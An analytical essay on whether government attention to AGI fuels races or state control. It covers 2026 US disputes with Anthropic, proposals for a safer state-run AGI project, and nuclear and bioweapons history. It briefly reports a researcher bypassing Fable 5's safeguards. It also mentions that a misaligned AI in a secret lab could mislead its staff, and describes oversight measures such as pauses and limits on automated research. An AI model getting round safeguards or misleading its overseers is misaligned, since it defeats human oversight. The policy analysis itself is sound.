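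On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order can look like the commission's proposal because it describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the effort's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform, train AI models for science, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department must choose at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

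The order doesn't mention AGI. Its goals are scientific results, and a fusion researcher could use its models even if nobody had built a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. A government that had never heard of AGI timelines might well have started the same programme. In the race model, the order doesn't add another team competing to build the first AGI.

The Genesis Mission could still bring AGI closer. Developers may learn how to automate AI research from agents that automate experiments, and better semiconductors would help to train larger models. The comparison with the Manhattan Project may sound more threatening in Beijing than the list of scientific challenges does. Even so, the mission is better evidence that the government wants to use AI widely than that it is racing to AGI.

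### Would governments race anyway?

Governments were promoting AI long before most officials took AGI seriously. In 2016 the Obama administration thought general AI was decades away and still wanted more AI research. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, and later that year Vladimir Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world. David Sacks mocked predictions of imminent AGI in 2025 while the administration he worked for was removing rules on AI developers. On this view, warning governments about AGI can't start a race, because they have already joined one.

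The reply is right about much of the spending, because governments would want data centres, chip factories and military AI anyway. The Genesis Mission and the 2025 cuts to regulation are evidence for this view.

Belief in AGI can make competition between countries more dangerous. Countries that compete over ordinary AI gain and lose customers year after year, and second place is still worth having. A country could compete this way without taking any of the risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Belief in AGI introduces a finish line. It can persuade a government that second place is worthless, which raises enmity. It can also persuade a government that a small lead will decide everything, which makes cutting corners more tempting.

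In the United States, Ben Buchanan and the commission treated the prospect of AGI arriving soon as a reason to compete, and Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has emphasised the risk of not being first. But Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would make little sense if it believed it was in a race for national survival. The Commerce Department tightened some of the rules again in November 2026.

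In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) claims that countries talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. If he is right, the public record understates how much AGI already drives competition. Outsiders can't easily check this directly, but they can look at what officials give up to develop AGI faster.

The clearest sign that attention had started or sped up a race would be a government dropping a safety test because a rival was close. American officials shortened the proposed review of new models in June 2026, but the review was voluntary, and officials who just disliked regulation might have done the same.

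## How attention can lead to state control of AI companies

A government can control an AI company without owning it by asking for briefings, attaching conditions to contracts, restricting exports and requiring licences. Policy researchers call this soft nationalisation. Although the Trump administration opposed new AI regulation, it used several of these methods on Anthropic in 2026.

### The ladder of control

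The table lists the main ways the US government could control AI developers, from the mildest to the most drastic. Officials can skip steps.

| Step | Legal power | What would have to happen | Used on AI by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal monitoring and pressure | None needed | An official takes an interest | Yes |
| Contracts | Procurement law, including powers to exclude a risky supplier | An agency wants a product, or objects to its supplier | Yes |
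| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department decides that foreign access threatens national security | Yes, for 18 days |
| Compulsory contracts and control of supplies | Defense Production Act | The president decides that national defence requires them | No, although Biden used the act to demand reports |
| Licences to train or release models | A new law | Congress passes it | No |
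| A state-run project | Funding from Congress, and probably a new law | The president and Congress decide not to leave AGI to private companies | No |

Informal pressure works because officials have stronger powers in reserve. Gold described the Super Intelligence Force's October warning to AI companies as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. The task force cannot issue fines, but every developer had seen the Commerce Department act against Anthropic in June.

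Export law gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over technology with both civilian and military uses. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that arms export rules and the president's emergency economic powers might also apply. But officials designed export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. A frontier model usually stays on American servers while people abroad use it over the internet, and it isn't settled when that counts as an export.

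The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", as Hastings-Woodhouse explains. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. A president could try to direct so many chips and data centres to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The act's wording appears to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

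Seizing a company outright would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* puts Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, which would be about $150 billion a year today. Buying Anthropic alone would therefore cost as much as six years of Apollo at its peak, and a president has little reason to pay that much if a letter can get them most of what they want.

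### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic willingly supplied the American military. It put its Claude models on classified government networks in June 2024 and claimed to be the first company to do so with frontier models. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic was also one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

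In February 2026, during contract negotiations, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to what the Pentagon could do with Claude. It didn't want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought its models were too unreliable. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies on its classified systems.

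Anthropic sued. One court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Pentagon remove the company's products from its own systems. Some government contractors became cautious about using Claude, while it became much more popular with the public.

The dispute was about what the military could do with existing models, so it would make sense even if nobody in the Pentagon believed in AGI. The dispute shows that a private developer can refuse a government's terms, defend itself in court and stay in business. But one company's refusal doesn't stop the government if eight others will help, and the Pentagon found replacements within about two months.

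### The June export controls

In April, Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June, it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went to selected customers with some of those safeguards removed.

Relations between Anthropic and the White House were already poor. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* relies mainly on two unnamed White House officials. They said they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Officials at the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls, but others in the administration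 thought that was too drastic.

Then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration that one of his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a *Politico* report, officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, three days after Fable 5's release.

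The letter barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The letter was the first known use of American export powers against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

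The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about why the government imposed export controls on the company's models. Trump's adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Semafor also reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public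 models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Both accounts of the jailbreak could be true, because someone can bypass a safeguard and still get only what they could find elsewhere. The extra recipients are a more serious problem. If the officials are right, Anthropic gave a model it considered dangerous to about 45% more organisations than the officials had approved, and took days to name the extra ones. A person close to the company denied that it had withheld the suspect firm's name. Outsiders can't settle this from anonymous briefings, and the government never had to prove its case in public.

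The controls didn't last long. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported the change. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Using export controls didn't violate the order, because they come from a separate law. But developers learned that the government could take a model off the market within hours, and they didn't know what would make it do so again. Anthropic argued that banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all frontier releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through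 a transparent process set out in law. That power would be higher on the ladder than the export controls, but companies would know the rules and could challenge a decision.

Officials were worried about hacking and China, and nothing in these accounts suggests an AGI forecast influenced them. An administration that expected AGI within two years would have the same powers and a stronger motive to use them. However, the June letter restricted who could use two finished models and didn't forbid Anthropic from training a more capable one.

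### Would fewer AGI projects be safer?

In March 2025 a writer on AI alignment, who claimed no expertise in government or law, argued online that governments would probably take control of AGI. The writer wanted people worried about AI to work out whether to try to make this happen sooner.

Governments would have a motive to take control of AI companies, because AGI could invent new weapons and change the balance of power. They would want to have AGI and keep it from others, as they did with nuclear weapons. Politicians might be slow to realise this, but national security officials' job is to think about rival powers, and AI has been improving steadily enough to give them some warning.

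Governments would also have the means to take control. The writer imagined a couple of officials visiting each leading developer to say that their bosses just wanted to follow its progress, and that nobody wanted the fuss of involving Congress. Existing security laws were probably broad enough to make refusing unwise. A company that moved abroad would come under another government's control instead.

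The main benefit of state control would be fewer AGI projects. Each additional project creates another chance that somebody will build a misaligned system by accident, or that its owner will misuse an obedient one, perhaps by attacking first out of fear that a rival will. Governments are also often more patient than companies. The United States and China might agree to stop AGI from spreading to anyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons, and offer other countries a share of the civilian benefits in return.

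The writer took the potential harms of state control just as seriously. It could give enormous power to dangerous leaders who would then be very hard to remove. It could also turn a contest between companies into one between governments with a history of distrust and war, which might deploy AGI before anyone had aligned it. The writer didn't know whether governments would act in time, or whether it would be good if they did, but thought state control might be the least bad option.

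One commenter doubted that politicians could take over technology companies, because those companies can influence elections through search results and news feeds, and they run the services officials would use to plan a takeover. The writer answered that this might protect Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The events of June 2026 support the writer, since a few phone calls and a letter were enough to make Anthropic comply the same day.

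Merging AI projects into one reduces risk more when the projects' risks are independent. Suppose six projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so a single government project would be safer even if haste made it five times as dangerous as any of the six. But the risks are probably not independent, since leading developers train their models in similar ways. If either all six projects would cause a catastrophe or none would, the total risk is only 5%, and merging them into one rushed project would increase it. The case for state control is therefore stronger for misuse, which depends on how many people have access, than for misalignment, which may depend on a problem that every developer shares.

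### Predictions of a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected AI companies to take part, much as defence contractors do now, and thought a government project was necessary for security and to keep America ahead.

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected control to grow in smaller steps as officials became more concerned. So far, their account fits 2026 better than a sudden takeover does. The administration used procurement, export law and public pressure as disputes came up, and it did not take over any company. But it also retreated within weeks in June, which neither account would predict.

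In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would be unwise. They thought a single project would end racing among Western developers but might intensify the race with China, and they weren't sure it would be more secure against theft. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, because several companies can compete with each other and expose each other's abuses.

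Barnett and Scher compare a government project with three alternatives. In their preferred scenario, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "light-touch" scenario, companies carry on much as they do now. In the third, countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, which keeps progress slow. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
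|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In their view, moving from a light touch to a national project greatly reduces misuse, but it increases the danger of war and tyranny and leaves the risk of losing control just as high. They think speed matters more than the number of projects, since a government rushing to automate AI research would have little time to notice a problem. Scher is Barnett's colleague and also prefers a halt, so their ratings aren't independent evidence that a halt is best.

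Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail:

- the United States loses its lead
- dangerous capabilities spread
- a war breaks out
- hardware or software limits stop progress
- the AI is misaligned
- even superintelligence doesn't give a decisive advantage
- the people in charge abuse their power or can't agree to use it

The project would have to avoid all seven failures to reach its goals. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each, independently of the others, it would succeed about 48% of the time. Some of these failures would be harmless by themselves, though. If AI stopped improving, for example, nobody would get superintelligence.

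They disagree with Aschenbrenner most about what a national project should do as AI starts to automate its own improvement. He would keep going and use some of America's lead for safety work, while they would switch the project to pursuing a global halt. They admit that centralising AI development could make a halt easier, because the government would have fewer developers to stop. But the project's leaders would have to give up the power they had set it up to gain.

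### How to make a state-run project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run an AGI project. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about how to make such a project less dangerous. Her priorities are to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to preserve the option of abandoning a rapid push for AGI, and to plan from the start for the world after AGI. That plan would include how to use an advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. She also proposes seven safety features.

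| Feature | How it would work | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical teams report at set intervals, when computing grows by a set amount, and when a model shows a listed capability; staff can object anonymously | Leaders learn of a danger too late |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can halt training briefly; longer pauses need senior approval | The project continues past a known danger |
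| Independent board | Civilian experts have legal power to refuse training or internal use of a model | Strategic goals override safety |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that safety measures work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Managers miss failures or understate risks |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts separate from the developers track China and plan for theft, war threats and coups | Exaggerated fears of a rival speed up the project; leaders improvise in a crisis |
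| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Rivals want to stop but can't trust each other |
| Limits on automated research | The board approves how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up research | AI research outpaces human oversight |

The pause rule is modeled on a practice in Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. To resume training or move to the next stage, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to continue. Decisions that are hard to reverse would require a two-thirds vote or some other supermajority.

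For the reporting system, Hastings-Woodhouse draws on the channel that American agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, that channel cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Time is also one reason for the limit on automation. She estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours checking it.

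A single project would have a clear advantage over competing companies because it could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American developer would carry on. The companies' September accord also calls for auditors and board committees, but these have no legal power to stop a training run.

However, Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't think anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would have to pause, possibly for years, and a government that had created it to beat China would be very reluctant to allow that. Congress could give the board a legal veto before the project began, when refusing would be easier. But if Congress followed her model, the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, the president would still choose the members. The Senate must confirm that board's members,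 and no more than three of the five can come from one party, but these limits would help only if senators cared about safety too.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

A state-run AGI project would almost certainly be secret. Secrecy helps protect a model's weights from spies and can keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

A secret project would have fewer people looking for mistakes. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. A researcher at Amazon still found a way round them within days. If Fable 5 had been secret, that researcher might never have seen it. The flaw would also have mattered less, because criminals couldn't have used the model, but secrecy doesn't give the same protection when the model itself is the danger. A misaligned AI inside a classified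 laboratory could mislead the people who work there, and fewer outsiders could correct them.

Security rules can exclude safety staff as well. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use its two best models, whatever their jobs. A permanent rule like this would seriously harm alignment research, which depends on people from many countries.

Staff who saw a danger would also find it hard to report. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but researchers may struggle to prove that a future AI system poses one. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read those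 reports after officials remove anything that would threaten national security.

Public scrutiny matters most if the government itself misuses AI. Americans know about Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance because Anthropic, as a separate company, could publish them and sue. An official running a classified project could be fired for doing the same, and the public might never hear about the dispute.

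Much of the project could stay open without exposing the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the verification research outside the most secret part of the project, so that scientists from other countries could work on it. A government could also publish incidents, safety test results and the rules for pausing, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This would give foreign governments some evidence that the project was cautious.

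## What happened when governments noticed nuclear and biological weapons

People who call for a state-run AGI project usually have the Manhattan Project in mind, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It grew out of warnings from scientists, many of whom wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Governments ignored some of these warnings, responded to others with a little money, and eventually launched a huge industrial effort. Governments responded differently to biological weapons, because nobody found a reliable way to check who was making them.

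### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would multiply and could power a bomb. He patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard's efforts as a possible precedent for AI. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it, and events would probably have gone much the same way without it.

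The danger became more concrete when chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. Szilard asked other physicists in the field not to publish anything that would help build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, first answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely result, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In March 1939 Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, and he agreed to hold back his papers. British physicists and journals seemed willing to cooperate.

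Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. They disliked secrecy and needed discoveries to win funding. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. A mistaken press release made them think the Americans had already published. On 22 April they reported that each split atom released three or four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany then wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

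If Joliot had agreed, the secret would probably have lasted months rather than years. Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he helped keep two results out of print. One was a way to make plutonium, which turned out to be the easier material for a bomb. The other was Fermi's finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in an American journal that same year, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed.

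### The letter to Roosevelt and the British calculation

Szilard also wanted the American government to act. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October, and eight days later Roosevelt replied that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). The board became the Uranium Committee, and the physicists received $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

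Szilard's letter warning the American government about nuclear weapons achieved little. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, but Grace concludes that the committee set up in response to the letter doesn't appear to have caused this acceleration. Ord gives Szilard more credit because the letter paid for early experiments, though he also describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Without the letter, those experiments would have started later, but the large programme might still have begun at about the same time.

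A calculation made in Britain had a much larger effect. In 1939 a French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need at least 13 tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that "a pound or two" might be enough. Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb that an aircraft could carry seem possible. They sent the government a secret memorandum, and officials set up the MAUD committee to check it.

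The British committee reported in July 1941 that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men lobbied for a much bigger effort. By September 1942 the project had a forceful manager, General Leslie Groves, and top priority for supplies.

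Ord thinks the United States would have been very unlikely to build a bomb during the war without British help. Pearl Harbor must also have mattered, since it made the government far more willing to spend on weapons after December 1941. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times the British estimate, and an accurate figure might have discouraged officials. They were responding to a specific weapon with a stated mass and price, details that most AGI forecasts lack.

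A new government body does not necessarily help. Roosevelt's committee was supposed to handle warnings about the bomb, but its chairman held back the MAUD report, the best warning it received.

### Fear of a German bomb

Frisch and Peierls argued that no shelter could protect people from a German atomic bomb, so the best defence was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Many scientists joined the American and British programmes for this reason. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Germany had started early, and later spent more on V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb.

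In 1942 the Germans gave their bomb work a low priority, and their programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. The Allies didn't know this because they did little spying on the programme until late in the war. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, later attributed the Nazi government's interest in nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb. Heisenberg had reasons to play down German ambitions, but if he was right, fear of a rival bomb encouraged nuclear work on both sides.

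Better information could have slowed one side or sped up the other. Some American scientists might have stopped work if they had known about the German decision. But Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme in 1942 if they had known what the Americans were doing. Ignorance was also dangerous, because in 1943 American scientists began theoretical work on poisoning food with radioactive material out of fear that Germany might do it first. They dropped the idea when they decided that Germany was unlikely to attack in this way.

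By the end of 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies had found papers showing that Germany had no bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

By then officials had other reasons to continue, including avoiding an invasion of Japan and impressing the Soviet Union. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, had said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition never reached him. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Scientists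 could get the government interested in the bomb, but they could not withdraw their warning once its main premise turned out to be false.

The project did take one danger seriously despite the race. In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this. He thought a disaster would be worse than a rival's victory, which corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the formal race model. The scientists checked and correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, but no outsider could review their work. In 1954 American weapons scientists miscalculated how one form of lithium would behave, and the Castle Bravo test was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

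### What Stalin learned from silence

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born in 1913"). Ord says that the Soviets had already drawn this conclusion in 1940, so Flyorov may not have been the first, but either way the secrecy around American results alerted the Soviets to the research.

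Stalin started a small nuclear programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and he would probably have done so at about that time even if Flyorov had never written to him. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued from published research in February 1941 that uranium could release enormous energy, but no weapons programme followed. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) credits such spies' reports with increasing the Kremlin's interest. The Wilson Center credits both scientists and intelligence for the programme.

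The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, and its head, Igor Kurchatov, had to plead for more support. Stalin expanded it greatly only after Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. A rival's spending and then a successful explosion persuaded him far more than a physicist's argument. AI companies regularly publish both kinds of evidence, in their investment plans and new models, so a government today hardly needs a scientist like Flyorov to alert it.

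### The slow path to restraint

In 1944, before anybody had used the atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent an arms race. He urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb and make them partners in controlling it. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea. The Western allies would have given up little by telling the Soviets, since Soviet spies already had many of the details.

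In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violations, with no state holding a veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a summary of research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, concludes that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical".

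The failure counts against the strategy of gaining a secure US lead in AGI and then negotiating. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it kept that monopoly for three more years without reaching an agreement. The Soviets wouldn't accept inspections that might leave them permanently behind, and the Americans wouldn't disarm on trust.

Governments agreed to limit nuclear testing after two frightening events. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test fell on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow offered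 no more than three. The ban reduced fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and were to get help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries also relied on a superpower's protection, but the inspections made their promises easier to believe.

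This took 23 years from the first bombs, and by 1968 the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear weapons. The restraint isn't permanent either. In *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, the physicist Alex Glaser (2025) says the number of weapons is now rising for the first time since the Cold War. Official attention produced the weapons and an arms race before it made nuclear weapons somewhat safer, and the world survived the years in between partly by luck.

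### Attention hazards and al-Qaeda's anthrax

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a defender who keeps talking about one danger shortens that search. Bostrom adds that hiding an idea clumsily can have the same effect, because an adversary may infer that it is valuable, as Flyorov did.

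The clearest example comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief about biological weapons. He said the group had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. The group began a programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

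Zawahiri's explanation may be incomplete. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought that a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995 had prompted al-Qaeda's interest. Harmouch (2026) traces it to a longstanding ambition, and bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and American warnings probably led it to pursue a particular type, but they didn't give it the ability to make one. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001.

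Governments can also misread an attack. In October 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the letters used Islamist slogans, and President Bush thought they showed that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the government's own biological weapons defence programme, who died before any trial. By then the government had greatly increased its spending on biodefence research, which gave more people access to dangerous germs.

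A warning about AGI carries a different attention hazard because its audience is governments that can afford to act on it. Al-Qaeda couldn't make an anthrax weapon with a few thousand dollars, but a large state convinced of AGI's power can buy chips and hire researchers. However, company leaders already advertise that power every week, so one more warning adds less to the danger than Cohen's warning with the bag of sugar did.

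### A treaty that failed and rules that worked

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

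*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, got money for his neglected field by promoting the military potential of genetic engineering. He told Soviet leaders that the new technology was powerful and that the Soviet Union was behind the West, and they responded by building weapons.

Western biologists warned about the same technology, with a much better result. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the new microbes might be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976,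 and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

The scientists at Asilomar had an easier problem than Szilard. A pause delayed their work by some months, and no government expected the experiments to decide a war. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting did nothing about Biopreparat. Asilomar shows that researchers can slow themselves down when a funder can enforce the rules and no rival gains much by breaking them.

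### How AI compares

RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption, and found no perfect analogue. Four features explain much of the difference between the nuclear and biological cases, and AI only partly shares each one.

| | Atomic bomb | Biological weapons | Gene splicing, 1975 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a military use clear early? | Yes, by 1940 | Yes | Not to most Western researchers | Yes, along with many civilian uses |
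| Who pays? | States | Mostly states | Mostly public funders | Companies, investors and customers; states are one buyer |
| What can inspectors count? | Uranium and plutonium | Very little | Little, but grants gave funders control | Chips, but not copies of a trained model |
| How many leading rivals? | One state in 1945, two in 1949, five by 1964 | A few states | Many laboratories, with little reason to race | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

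When a technology has an early military use, the armed forces get involved before anyone has written safety rules. When Roosevelt read the British findings on the atomic bomb in 1941, he reserved policy questions for a small political committee, and the scientists lost their say in policy. AI's military value is also obvious, but millions of people already use it, so no government can decide its future in complete secrecy.

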